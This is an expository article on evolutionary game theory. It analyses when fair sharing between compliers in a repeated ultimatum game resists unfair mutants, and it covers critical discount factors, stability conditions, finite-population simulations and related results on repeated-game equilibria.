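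At δ = 0.9, an unfair offerer averages 0.855 against complier accepters, while a complier offerer averages 0.5, so mₒ is −0.355. An unfair accepter averages 0.095 against complier offerers, while a complier accepter averages 0.5, so mₐ is 0.405. If the two mutants could invade only together, Cressman's condition would count the pair of compliers as stable. But the pair is unstable because unfair offerers can appear without unfair accepters, and they earn far more than complier offerers.

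There are two well-known alternatives. The mathematical biologist Peter Taylor's condition adds the margins of the two roles. A stricter condition, which goes back to Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), requires residents to do better than mutants in both roles. It must exclude mutants that appear in only one role, because the other role has no mutants for residents to outperform. The table applies all three conditions to two compliers at δ = 0.9, with equal shares of mutants where both roles have them.

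| Condition | Residents must do better | Unfair mutants in both roles | Unfair offerers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cressman | in at least one role that has mutants | passes | fails |
| Taylor | in total across the two roles | passes, by 0.05 | fails |
| Selten | in both roles | fails | not considered |

The pair fails Selten's condition because of the joint invasion, and the other two conditions because of the invasion by offerers alone. Dubey and colleagues show that every strict Nash equilibrium, where a player in either role would lose by switching alone, meets all three conditions. They also show that, under the replicator dynamics, the population returns to such an equilibrium after a small disturbance.

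In a game of this kind, only a strict equilibrium satisfies Cressman's condition. With a single role, a resident that ties with a mutant can still be stable if it does better against that mutant than the mutant does against itself. But a mutant offerer never meets another offerer, so if the accepters have not changed, nothing breaks the tie. Geritz (2011) used a mutant that differs in only one role to prove the same result for the summed condition.

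Residents can meet Selten's condition even when mutants do as well as they do. In one of Dubey and colleagues' examples, mutants in each role do worse than the residents only when they meet mutants in the other role. The resident pair meets Selten's condition, but after a small disturbance almost every path leads to some other mixture of strategies. In games where members of the same role also play each other, some stable mixtures can meet Cressman's condition but fail the others. Offerers in the ultimatum game never play other offerers, so that difference doesn't affect the thresholds here.

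### Where the critical value comes from

With complier accepters, a complier offerer earns 1 − h in every round, for an expected total of (1 − h)/(1 − δ). An unfair offerer earns nothing in the first round and 1 − l in every later one, for an expected total of δ(1 − l)/(1 − δ). The unfair offerer earns less if

δ < (1 − h)/(1 − l).

This is the maximum threshold that Mandal and colleagues found. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, it is 0.526. The expected length at the threshold is (1 − l)/(h − l), which is 2.1 rounds for these values.

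Counting rounds gives the same result. Compared with a complier, an unfair offerer loses 0.5 points in the first round and gains 0.45 in each later round, so it breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1. At δ = 0.3, the game lasts 1.4 rounds on average, and an unfair offerer expects 0.41 points in total while a complier expects 0.71. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the unfair offerer expects 8.55 points while the complier expects 5.

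The threshold of 0.526 equals the 52.6% from the single-round game because, in both games, low offers are profitable if the offerer faces a low demand more than 52.6% of the time. In a single round, this means more than 52.6% of accepters must demand little. In the repeated game, a complier accepter facing low offers demands little in every round after the first, and those rounds make up a share δ of all expected rounds.

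Once δ is above the threshold, no other offerer does better than the unfair one against complier accepters. As with tit for tat, only three plans need checking. An offerer who always offers high earns 0.5 every round. One who alternates low and high offers earns 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, and so on, because each high offer brings back the high demand. The third plan is to offer low forever. The threshold therefore applies to every possible offerer, including those with long memories. Below it, some mutants still tie, such as a fair offerer who never has to respond to a low demand, so the pair is strictly stable only against the unfair mutants in this contest.

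### Both margins

An unfair accepter faces the opposite sequence. It gets the high share in the first round, since a complier offerer starts high, and the low share from then on. When unfair mutants are rare, the margins of two compliers are therefore

- (1 − h) − δ(1 − l) for offerers, and
- δ(h − l) for accepters.

| δ | Expected rounds | Offerers' margin | Accepters' margin |
|---|---|---|---|
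| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.215 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | −0.165 | 0.315 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.355 | 0.405 |

The accepters' margin is positive at every δ above 0, so the offerers' margin alone sets the critical value. But the accepters' margin shrinks to zero as δ approaches 0, because an offerer can punish a low demand only in a later round. Two compliers are therefore stable in short repeated games but not in a game that always ends after one round, where an accepter loses nothing by demanding little.

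Under the replicator dynamics, the margins are also the rates at which rare unfair mutants decline. At δ = 0.1, unfair offerers decline nine times as fast as unfair accepters. The smaller of the two margins is largest at δ = 0.36, where both are 0.16. By this measure, the arrangement is safest when games last about 1.6 rounds on average, well below the critical length.

Above the critical value, offerers change first. At δ = 0.9, a complier accepter still earns more than an unfair one as long as at least 1.2% of offerers are compliers, because it keeps getting the high share from them. So the accepters keep their strategy while almost every offerer turns unfair, and they end up with the low share in nearly every round. Below 1.2%, unfair accepters earn more, but by at most 0.005 a round, which they gain by not refusing the first offer.

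### The size of the low offer

When the low share is smaller, an unfair offerer gains more from each round of compliance, and the game must be shorter for compliers to resist. These values assume a high share of 0.5.

| Low share l | Gain in each later round, h − l | Critical δ | Expected rounds at the critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
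| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 11 |

The critical length never falls below two rounds, because even an offerer who gives away almost nothing needs one later round to recover the loss from the first. It rises steeply only as the low share approaches one half, where the split is nearly fair. The accepters' margin, δ(h − l), shrinks at the same time, so compliers are stable in longer games but by a smaller margin.

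A less generous high share also raises the limit. If h were 0.4, the critical value would be 0.63, or an expected length of 2.7 rounds. Complier offerers would keep 0.6 a round, so they would have more to lose in the first round and less to gain afterwards.

Mandal and colleagues suggest that their model could describe long-term wage negotiations, recurring sales and food sharing among animals that hunt together. Many of these relationships last far longer than 2.1 rounds. In a game expected to last ten rounds, two compliers would be stable only if the low share were above 0.44. This way of sustaining fairness would therefore fail in a long employment relationship where one side could push the other down to 5%.

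### Why a fair accepter removes the limit

The offerers' margin depends on how accepters respond to a low offer, and the accepters' margin depends on how offerers respond to a low demand. Four combinations of fair and complier strategies produce an equal split in every round. Their margins against the unfair pair are:

| Resident offerer and accepter | Offerers' margin | Accepters' margin | Stable against the unfair pair |
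|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, fair | 1 − h | 0 | never |
| Fair, complier | (1 − h) − δ(1 − l) | 0 | never |
| Complier, complier | (1 − h) − δ(1 − l) | δ(h − l) | below the critical δ |
| Complier, fair | 1 − h | δ(h − l) | at every δ between 0 and 1 |

Unconditional fairness helps to protect an equal split when accepters practise it, but not when offerers do. A fair accepter refuses every low offer, so an unfair offerer earns nothing however long the game lasts, and the offerers' margin is 0.5 at every δ. A complier offerer responds to a low demand with low offers, which gives accepters a reason to keep their demands high. A fair offerer gives them no such reason, because it offers an equal split regardless of the accepter's demand. Unfair accepters therefore tie with the residents, and neither pair with a fair offerer is stable at any δ.

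When unfair players are no longer rare, a longer game affects the two stable pairs in opposite ways. The next table shows how many accepters must be compliers, or fair, for a complier offerer to earn more than an unfair offerer when the other accepters are unfair.

| δ | Expected rounds | Complier accepters needed | Fair accepters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 59% | 39% |
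| 0.5 | 2 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 10 | no share is enough | 8% |

Against an unfair accepter, a complier offerer earns less than an unfair offerer only in the first round, when it gives away half. That loss matters less as the game gets longer. A fair accepter punishes an unfair offerer in every round, while a complier accepter does so only once.

Refusing a low offer also lowers the accepter's payoff. A fair accepter loses 0.05 in every round with an unfair offerer, while a complier accepter loses it only in the first. At δ = 0.9, fair accepters earn more than unfair ones only if more than 11% of offerers are compliers; for complier accepters, the threshold is 1.2%. The loss is tiny while unfair offerers are rare, but a complier accepter then earns exactly as much as a fair one, because neither ever receives a low offer. Mandal and colleagues' other contests show that the pair with a fair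 accepter does not resist every unfair pair, although it resists this one at every game length.

### A worked extension: accepters who hold out longer

Compliers, which refuse one low offer before giving in, and fair accepters, which never give in, are the two ends of a range. Mandal and colleagues did not study the accepters in between, but the same calculation covers them.

Suppose an accepter demands the high share for the first k rounds against an offerer who makes only low offers, and then demands the low share for as long as the low offers continue. An unfair offerer earns nothing for k rounds and 1 − l afterwards. Round k + 1 takes place with probability δᵏ, so the offerer's average is δᵏ(1 − l). This is less than the resident's 1 − h if

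δ < ((1 − h)/(1 − l))^(1/k).

With k = 1 this is the complier's threshold. As k grows, the threshold approaches 1, and in the limit the accepter is fair.

| Rounds of refusal, k | Critical δ | Expected rounds at the critical δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complier) | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 32 |
| no limit (fair accepter) | 1 | no maximum |

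If an accepter eventually yields, the fair arrangement is stable only up to a critical expected game length. For large k, each extra round of refusal raises this length by about 1.6 rounds, so the accepter must be ready to hold out for roughly 64% of the game's expected length. This takes seven rounds at δ = 0.9 and 64 at δ = 0.99. As before, low offers benefit an offerer only if low demands make up more than 52.6% of the rounds the offerer can expect.

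Accepters with k above 1 have to count low offers, because the partner's last move doesn't reveal how many came before it. This takes more memory than the model allows. Faced with low offers, a reactive accepter who starts high and never randomises must either yield after one round or never yield. This may be why the model produces a sharp contrast between an arrangement that fails after 2.1 rounds and one with no limit.

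An accepter loses little by holding out, compared with the value of a fair relationship. At δ = 0.9, refusing an unfair offerer for seven rounds instead of one lowers the accepter's expected payoff by about 0.21 points, while ten rounds of equal sharing are worth 5. But that offerer never changes its behaviour, so the accepter who refuses gets nothing back. Refusing benefits accepters as a group by making unfair offerers rarer. Among complier offerers, accepters with different values of k earn the same, so selection doesn't keep k high. Whenever a few unfair offerers appear, selection slightly favours accepters who yield sooner.

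### The order of moves

In the ordinary ultimatum game, the accepter responds after seeing the offer. In the model by Mandal and colleagues, the players move simultaneously, which they list as a limitation, and the complier's threshold depends on this timing. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same shares and basic strategies but has the offerer move first in each round. A complier accepter then copies the offer it has just received, so it agrees to a low offer immediately, which corresponds to k = 0 in the extension.

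Against such an accepter, an unfair offerer gets 0.95 from the first round on and never has a loss to recover, so two compliers would be unstable at every δ, even below 0.526. A complier offerer with a fair accepter would keep the same margins as before, because the accepter still refuses every low offer and the offerer still responds to a low demand in the next round. Patra and colleagues did not test this comparison directly, since their game also includes a resource that agreements deplete and refusals allow to recover. But the payoffs imply that when accepters see the offer first, even a very short game protects fairness only if they refuse at least one low offer before yielding.

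## Does fairness last when new strategies keep arising?

Fairness does not last forever in the repeated sharing game, whatever the game's length. For every pair of strategies that shares equally, some mutants earn just as much. Once these mutants spread by chance, unfair players can profit. The same kind of indirect invasion undermines reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Short games block one route from fairness to unfairness, and in simulations by Mandal and colleagues, fairness was more common in short games than in long ones. But the advantage of short games depends on compliers opening high, and some of it comes from the choice of mutants.

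### Four fair pairs against three unfair ones

Mandal and colleagues tested the four pairs that share equally in every round against three unfair pairs, which settle on low offers and low demands by the second round. The table gives the results that follow from the payoffs, with the offerer listed first in each pair. Where the result changes at the critical value of 0.526, the entry gives the result below that value, then the result above it.

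| Fair residents | Against unfair, unfair | Against unfair, complier | Against complier, unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, fair | tie | tie | tie |
| Fair, complier | tie / invaded | holds / invaded | tie |
| Complier, complier | stable / invaded | holds / invaded | holds |
| Complier, fair | stable | tie | holds |

- **Stable:** rare mutants in both roles earn less than the residents.
- **Holds:** the two pairs have one strategy in common, and the mutant in the other role earns less.
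- **Tie:** no rare mutant earns more than the residents, but at least one earns the same.
- **Invaded:** unfair offerers earn more than the residents.

Only the "stable" entries meet the formal condition that Mandal and colleagues use. Fairness meets it in two of the twelve contests below the critical value and in one above it.

This count makes fairness look weaker than it is. When two compliers face unfair offerers and complier accepters, the "mutant" accepters are identical to the residents. The condition requires the residents to do better than these accepters, which is impossible, so the pair fails at every δ. Yet at δ = 0.3 the unfair offerers, the only real mutants, would die out because they earn 0.285 a round while the residents earn 0.5.

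Below the critical value, no rare mutant earns more than the residents in any of the twelve contests. Above it, rare unfair offerers earn more than the residents in four contests, and in all four the resident accepters are compliers.

The results also differ among the unfair pairs when they are the residents. Unfair offerers with unfair accepters resist all four fair pairs at every δ. Unfair offerers with complier accepters resist the two pairs with fair accepters only above the critical value. At δ = 0.9, the unfair offerer in this pair earns 0.355 more than one who offers half, and the complier accepter earns 0.045 more than a fair one. Below the critical value, offering half earns more, so fairness can return. Complier offerers with unfair accepters never resist invasion, because accepters who demand the high share earn 0.45δ more.

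### How complier accepters open the way to unfair offers

Complier offerers with fair accepters are the most secure fair pair, but complier accepters can spread by drift because they do as well as fair accepters while every offer is high. An unfair offerer earns nothing from fair accepters and 0.95δ from compliers, so it does better than the resident offerers once compliers make up more than 0.526/δ of the accepters. This threshold is 88% at δ = 0.6, 58% at δ = 0.9 and 53% at δ = 0.99. When δ is below the critical value, unfair offerers have no advantage even if every accepter is a complier.

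In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors can cause their own decline by depleting the unconditional cooperators they exploit. Unfair offerers instead make the accepters they exploit more common. At δ = 0.9, a complier accepter gets 0.045 a round from an unfair offerer and a fair accepter gets nothing, so complier accepters spread as unfair offers become common.

### How fair offerers make high demands unnecessary

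Fairness can also break down at any δ if always-fair offerers replace complier offerers by drift. Once no complier offerers are left to punish low demands, unfair accepters can spread by drift. Unfair offerers then profit once unfair accepters make up more than 52.6% of all accepters if the rest are fair, or 32% at δ = 0.3 if the rest are compliers.

This decline can reverse if a complier offerer appears first. It earns more than a fair offerer from unfair accepters, and as its strategy spreads, accepters again gain by making high demands. A short game prevents unfair offerers from exploiting complier accepters, but it makes this recovery harder. Suppose that complier offerers have taken over while all accepters are still unfair. In a long game (δ = 0.9), an accepter who switches to high demands gains 0.405 a round, while an offerer who switches to unfair offers gains only 0.045. In a short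 game (δ = 0.3), the accepter gains 0.135 and the offerer 0.315.

### What happens in finite populations

Mandal and colleagues simulated equal populations of 2 to 100 offerers and accepters. Each role had four strategies (fair, unfair, complier and anti-complier), which gave 16 possible pairs. Every run began with unfair players in both roles. Mutations arose at a rate of 0.01 in each role, and each mutant either took over or died out before the next appeared. After 100,000 generations, the researchers measured fairness as the share of rounds in which both the offer and the demand were high. A generation here covers the whole contest between a mutant and the residents, rather than a single lifetime.

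Mandal and colleagues set a player's fitness to e^(w × average payoff), where w is the strength of selection, and used w = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At w = 0.1, fairness hardly varied with δ or population size. At the two higher values of w, fairness fell as δ rose, and in large populations it dropped suddenly near the critical δ of 0.526.

In populations of 50 with w = 1, the two most common pairs at δ = 0.3 were complier offerers with complier accepters and complier offerers with fair accepters. At δ = 0.9, pairs of two compliers had almost disappeared. Complier offerers with fair accepters still maintained some fairness, but unfair offerers with either unfair or complier accepters were more common than in the shorter game at δ = 0.3.

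The chance that a single mutant takes over explains much of this pattern. If the mutant earns d more per round than the residents, and the other role does not change, its chance in a population of N is

(1 − e^(−wd)) / (1 − e^(−Nwd)).

The table applies the formula to populations of 50 with w = 1, where a neutral mutant's chance is 2%.

| Mutant, and the players it would replace | Partners | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 |
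|---|---|---|---|
| Complier accepter, replacing fair accepters | complier offerers | 2% | 2% |
| Unfair offerer, replacing complier offerers | complier accepters | 0.0005% | 30% |
| Complier accepter, replacing unfair accepters | unfair offerers | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Complier offerer, replacing unfair offerers | complier accepters | 19% | almost 0 |
| Fair accepter, replacing unfair accepters | unfair offerers | 0.5% | 0.5% |
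| Complier offerer, replacing unfair offerers | fair accepters | 39% | 39% |

The pair of two compliers disappears from long games because an unfair offerer has a 30% chance of replacing the complier offerers, 15 times the chance of a neutral mutant. In short games, there is also another way back to fairness. Complier accepters are at only a small disadvantage against unfair ones and can replace them, after which complier offerers have a 19% chance of taking over. This second step almost never happens in long games, so a population can become fair only if accepters first start refusing every low offer and lose the little they were getting.

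The critical discount factor is visible only when randomness has little effect on which strategy takes over. Under weak selection, the difference between short and long games largely disappears. At w = 0.1, the unfair offerer's probability of taking over from compliers is about 1.1% at δ = 0.3 and 4.2% at δ = 0.9. Game length also matters proportionally less in small populations. At w = 1, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases this probability from 0.2% to 2.5% in a population of 100, but only from 8.9% to 11% in a population of ten.

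Mandal and colleagues also found less fairness in larger populations, at both low and high δ. Among unfair offerers, a fair accepter has a 7.9% chance of replacing unfair accepters in a population of ten, but about 0.03% in a population of 100.

### Do short games really favour fairness?

Mandal and colleagues conclude that short repeated games favour fairness, both against rare mutants and over the long term. For two compliers, this result depends heavily on their first moves. If complier accepters opened with a low demand, unfair offerers would have no first-round loss to recover and could invade at any δ. Two compliers would alternate between an equal split and a refusal if only one of them opened low, and would stay at the unfair split for the whole game if both did.

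The model also leaves out mistakes, which Mandal and colleagues list as a subject for later work. A single mistake has the same effect on two compliers as a low opening by one of them:

| Round | Offer | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | equal split |
| 2 | low, by mistake | high | refusal |
| 3 | high | low | equal split |
| 4 | low | high | refusal |

Each player copies the other's previous move, so they keep alternating, and each averages 0.25 a round instead of 0.5. A second mistake either restores the original arrangement or leaves both players at the low share, depending on who makes it and when. If mistakes are rare and both players are equally likely to make them, two compliers in a very long game spend a quarter of the time sharing equally, half the time alternating and a quarter at the unfair split. In a game of about two rounds, a mistake does little damage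 because few rounds follow it.

Complier offerers with fair accepters recover much faster, because each mistake leads to only one refused round. Mistakes would also break the ties that allow drift, making one kind of decline in fairness less likely but speeding up the other. Fair accepters would earn more than complier accepters when paired with complier offerers, which makes it harder for complier accepters to spread. But fair offerers would earn more than complier offerers, because complier offerers respond to an accidental low demand with a low offer. Once fair offerers had taken over, unfair accepters would earn slightly more than fair accepters, because they accept accidental low offers that fair accepters refuse.

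Allowing more than two sizes of share would lower the limit on game length. Suppose a complier accepter lowered its demand to whatever it was last offered. It would refuse once after each new cut, so an unfair offerer would do best to cut once, to almost nothing. Two compliers could then resist only in games expected to last at most two rounds, compared with 2.1 when the low share is 0.05.

The timing of moves may matter more. In Patra and colleagues' stochastic ultimatum game, accepters see the offer before they decide, and agreements deplete a resource. They simulated the game with populations of 10 to 100 and δ from 0.1 to 0.99. When the resource grew quickly, fairness stayed high and varied little with δ. When it grew slowly, fairness in large populations fell as δ rose to intermediate values, where refusals were most common, and then recovered slightly.

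These simulations change both the timing and the resource, so they can't isolate the effect of either. But they show that fairness can survive in long games. At δ = 0.99 with a slow-growing resource, one common pattern combined equal sharing when the resource was plentiful with refusals when it was scarce. The refusals let the resource recover, which made equal sharing worthwhile again.

### Fair offers without repetition

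Fair offers can also persist in models without repetition. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied two very large populations learning to divide 40 units in a one-shot ultimatum game. All possible offers and minimum demands were equally common at the start. Without noise, most offers settled at 9 units, a little over a fifth of the total.

Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small share of players keep adopting random strategies. Offers settled at 7 units when both roles were equally noisy and at 9 when accepters were at least ten times noisier than offerers. When offerers were ten times noisier, offers fell to 2 or 3 units. An accepter loses little by refusing a low offer, and loses nothing by demanding more if nobody makes low offers. Selection against high demands is therefore weak, and noise can keep enough demanding accepters in the population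 to make low offers unprofitable. Gale and colleagues argued that accepters should be the noisier group because they lose less from their mistakes.

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues simulated 100 players who each acted as both proposer and responder. Across a range of mutation rates and moderate strengths of selection, average offers were between 30% and 50% of the total and average minimum demands were between 25% and 40%, close to what people offer and demand in experiments. Under strong selection, both averages fell towards zero.

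Much of this apparent fairness may come from how the models generate mutants. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out that both models draw new strategies evenly from the whole range, so the average mutant offers and demands about half even if the residents offer and demand almost nothing. When they let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, average offers and demands fell. Weaker selection could raise them again, but only because it pulls averages towards the middle of the range, which is one half.

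The published version, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), also compares the models with the minimum demands people report in experiments, and finds that the data do not fit any model in which refusing never brings a benefit. One remaining possibility is commitment, where players known to refuse low offers receive better ones. In another paper with the same title, Schank and Miller likewise argue that weak selection and frequent mutation cannot explain all the experimental patterns. In their 2026 simulations, generous offers evolved only when the population was divided into groups and players had to wait between births.

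In the repeated game, high demands benefit a player only while some offerers are compliers. Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, found a related weakness of fairness in one-shot games. A selfish strategy and a fair one were equally common on average until the researchers added players who offered half but accepted anything. Selfish players exploited the added players more than fair players did, which gave selfish players the advantage.

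Mandal and colleagues' simulations have their own mutation bias, because three of the four strategies in each role open high, so most mutants do too. This matters most when δ is close to 0, because nearly every game then ends after the opening moves. In this limit, if we ignore simultaneous mutations in both roles, the takeover formula gives an average fairness of about 42% with populations of 50 and w = 1. If mutants were equally likely to open high or low, it would be about 17%. More than half of the fairness in the shortest games therefore comes from the mix of available strategies. The sudden drop near δ = 0.526 must have another cause, because the same mutants arise on both sides of it.

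## How can one tell whether a strategy needs a long game or a short one?

Whether a strategy needs a long game or a short one depends on the order in which a mutant gains and loses against it. If the mutant gains first and loses later, the game must exceed a minimum length for the strategy to be stable, as with tit for tat. If the mutant loses first and gains later, the game must stay below a maximum length, as with two compliers. A mutant that gains, then loses, then gains again can create both limits, so that the residents are stable only in games of intermediate length.

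### Counting sign changes

Let dₙ be the payoff that a resident gets from another resident in round n, minus the payoff that a mutant gets from a resident in the same round. Since round n takes place with probability δⁿ⁻¹, the resident's expected lead over the whole game is

D(δ) = d₁ + d₂δ + d₃δ² + …

Rare mutants do worse than the residents when D is positive and better when it is negative. The critical discount factors are the values of δ between 0 and 1 at which D changes sign.

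With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector playing against tit for tat produces the differences −2, +2, +2, and so on. In the sharing game of Mandal and colleagues, an unfair offerer playing against complier accepters produces +0.5, −0.45, −0.45, and so on. Setting D to zero gives a minimum threshold of 0.5 for the first pair and a maximum threshold of 0.526 for the second.

A sequence with one sign change has at most one threshold. Suppose the first k differences are negative and the later ones positive. Dividing D by δᵏ⁻¹ doesn't change its sign. After the division, raising δ makes the positive terms larger and never makes the negative terms more negative, so the total rises and crosses zero at most once. It may never cross. If a defector gained 2 in round one and lost 2 in round two, with no difference afterwards, D would be −2 + 2δ, which is negative for every δ below 1.

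For longer patterns, one can use Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive solutions of an equation to the number of sign changes in its coefficients. *Real zeroes of random polynomials, II* (2016) states the version for infinite series, which covers D at every δ below 1. There can therefore be no more thresholds than sign changes in the differences, ignoring differences of zero.

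In very short games, D has the sign of the first nonzero difference. In very long games, it has the sign of the average difference per round, unless that average is zero. The number of thresholds is even if the two signs agree and odd if they differ.

| Resident | Mutant | Differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | constant defection | −2, +2, +2, +2, … | minimum of 0.50 |
| Tit for tat | alternation | −2, +3, −2, +3, … | minimum of 0.67 |
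| Win-stay lose-shift | constant defection | −2, +2, −2, +2, … | never resists |
| Tit for two tats | alternation | −2, 0, −2, 0, … | never resists |
| Complier offerer, with complier accepters | unfair offerer | +0.5, −0.45, −0.45, … | maximum of 0.53 |
| Complier offerer, with fair accepters | unfair offerer | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, … | always resists |

The second and third sequences both change sign infinitely often, but one has a single threshold and the other has none. When a block of differences repeats, one block is enough to determine the sign of D. For tit for tat against alternation, D has the same sign as −2 + 3δ, which changes sign once, at δ = 2/3.

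Running totals can also help. For the third sequence they are −2, 0, −2, 0, and so on, so win-stay lose-shift is not ahead of a constant defector at any fixed length. The expected payoff in a game of random length is a weighted average over fixed lengths, so win-stay lose-shift can't be ahead on average either. Descartes' rule also applies to the running totals, which never change sign more often than the differences themselves.

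### A strategy with both a minimum and a maximum

Consider a player who cooperates until the partner defects, punishes by defecting for four rounds, and then cooperates unconditionally for the rest of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector gets 5 from this player in the first round, 1 in each of the next four, and 5 in every round after that. Residents get 3 from each other throughout, so the differences are

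−2, +2, +2, +2, +2, −2, −2, −2, …

There are two sign changes. Adding up the series and multiplying by 1−δ gives an average lead per round of −2 + 4δ − 4δ⁵, so the residents resist constant defection only if

δ − δ⁵ ≥ 1/2.

This holds for δ between about 0.55 and 0.77, or expected lengths of 2.2 to 4.3 rounds. In shorter games, the punishment often never happens or ends too soon. In longer ones, the defector does better by enduring four bad rounds to reach a partner who will never punish again. Even at the best length, about three rounds, the residents lead by only 0.14 points per round.

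Constant defection is the most dangerous mutant here. After the first defection, nothing the mutant does can change the partner's later moves, so it might as well defect in every round. A mutant that delays its first defection faces the same comparison from that point on.

Changing the length of the punishment moves the upper limit much more than the lower one.

| Rounds of punishment | Range of δ | Expected rounds |
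|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | none | never stable |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.77 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 2.1 to 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 2.0 to 13 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.96 | 2.0 to 28 |
| no limit (grim trigger) | 0.50 and above | 2 or more |

The upper limit exists because the player forgives permanently, not because the punishment is short. If the player returned to its original rule after four rounds of punishment and punished the next defection too, a constant defector would gain 2 in one of every five rounds and lose 2 in each of the other four. The residents would then resist whenever δ is at least 0.52, with no upper limit.

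For other payoffs, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (T−R)/(T−P). The left-hand side, δ − δ⁵, never exceeds 0.535. Raising the temptation T from 5 to 5.4 increases the right-hand side to 0.545, so the strategy is not stable at any length. The two thresholds move towards each other as T rises, meet at about T = 5.3 and disappear above that.

### What the test leaves out

Some mutants tie with the residents in every round, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players. All the payoff differences are then zero, so there is no threshold. The test compares only payoffs earned against residents, so it can't detect an indirect invasion. In a game with two roles, each role needs its own test.

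Every result also depends on the mutant chosen, and a badly chosen one can make a fragile arrangement look safe. Suppose that accepters in the sharing game refuse the first low offer, accept the next four, and refuse the rest. The resident complier offerers get 0.5 a round. Compared with an unfair offerer, they earn 0.5 more in the first round, 0.45 less in each of the next four, and 0.5 more in every round after that. The unfair offerer does better than the residents only in games of about 2.6 to 3.6 expected rounds, so fairness seems safe in long games.

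But another offerer could make low offers for five rounds and then switch to high ones. It collects the same four gains and avoids the later refusals, so the difference is zero from round six on. Only one sign change remains, and this offerer does better than the residents in every game expected to last longer than about 2.2 rounds. Showing that a strategy is stable at some δ therefore requires finding its most successful opponent, as in the two-mutant argument for tit for tat.

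### Equilibrium payoffs that rise and fall with patience

Economists have found related irregularities in the set of average payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. More patient players cannot always reach every payoff that less patient ones can. *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) gives a simple example in which two players each choose between two actions. If they match on one action, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0. If they match on the other, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. If they don't match, both get 0.

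At δ = 1/8, the first round carries 7/8 of the total weight. If the first player gets the 1 in that round and the second player gets it in every later round, their averages are 7/8 and 1/8. At δ = 1/4, no sequence of moves produces these averages. The first round has a weight of 3/4 and the second 3/16. If the first player gets the 1 in both rounds, their average is at least 15/16, which is above 7/8. If they get it in the first round but not the second, their average is at most 13/16, which is below 7/8.

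The obstacle here is arithmetic, since neither player has a reason to deviate from either matching pair. A shared lottery removes this obstacle. If both players see the same random draw before they move, they can choose the first matching pair with probability 7/8 in every round, whatever δ is. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) presents a game in which the set of payoffs from strategies that never randomise does not grow steadily with δ, although it would if the players could use such a lottery.

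The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same kind of irregularity. In *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000) set R at 1, T at 2, P at 0 and S at −1. They looked for the highest average payoff one player can get in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one where no other outcome would give one player more without giving the other less. This maximum is 1.5 at δ = 0.5, falls to 1.3 at δ = 0.7 and is back at 1.5 at δ = 0.707. Between 0.707 and 0.75, a payoff of 1.5 is attainable at infinitely many values of δ, but every interval, however small, contains values at which it is not. From 0.75 on, it is always attainable.

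The sign test explains the fall and the recovery. Suppose that one player defects in the first round while the other cooperates, and that both cooperate from then on. The exploited player gets −1, +1, +1, and so on, compared with 0 in every round if cooperation breaks down, so accepting this is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.5. The favoured player averages 2 − δ, which falls as the game gets longer because the one profitable round counts for less. Two rounds of exploitation give the other player −1, −1, +1, +1, and so on, which is acceptable only from δ = 0.707. Each arrangement remains acceptable above its minimum δ, but the favoured player's best payoff falls until the game is long enough for the next arrangement. Mailath and colleagues found that, below δ = 0.75, a longer game never rules out a sequence of moves that was already an efficient equilibrium. The four-round punisher's cooperation,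 by contrast, breaks down when the game becomes too long.

Patience can also have an uneven effect on punishments. For a game with three actions, Berg's *Extremal pure strategies and monotonicity in repeated games* computes the lowest equilibrium payoff, which is the worst punishment players can credibly threaten. This payoff does not fall steadily as δ rises from 0.29 to 0.31. When δ is above 0.53, it stays at zero, the least a player can be held to.

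Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, surveyed symmetric games with two players and two actions. For each game, they looked for the smallest δ at which the players can reach every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. This condition is much stronger than the stability of one strategy, yet they found that the required δ is not very high in many games. It tends to depend on how large this set of payoffs is relative to all the payoffs the stage game allows. They also found that a small change in the stage game's payoffs can greatly alter which average payoffs the players can reach.

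### When players can leave

So far, δ alone has set the expected length of the game. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), players can also end a partnership after any round and find a new partner at random, who knows nothing about their past. Chance still ends each partnership with probability 1−δ after every round. But a pair in which someone would leave after round m lasts (1−δᵐ)/(1−δ) rounds on average, so the expected length depends on the players' strategies as well as δ.

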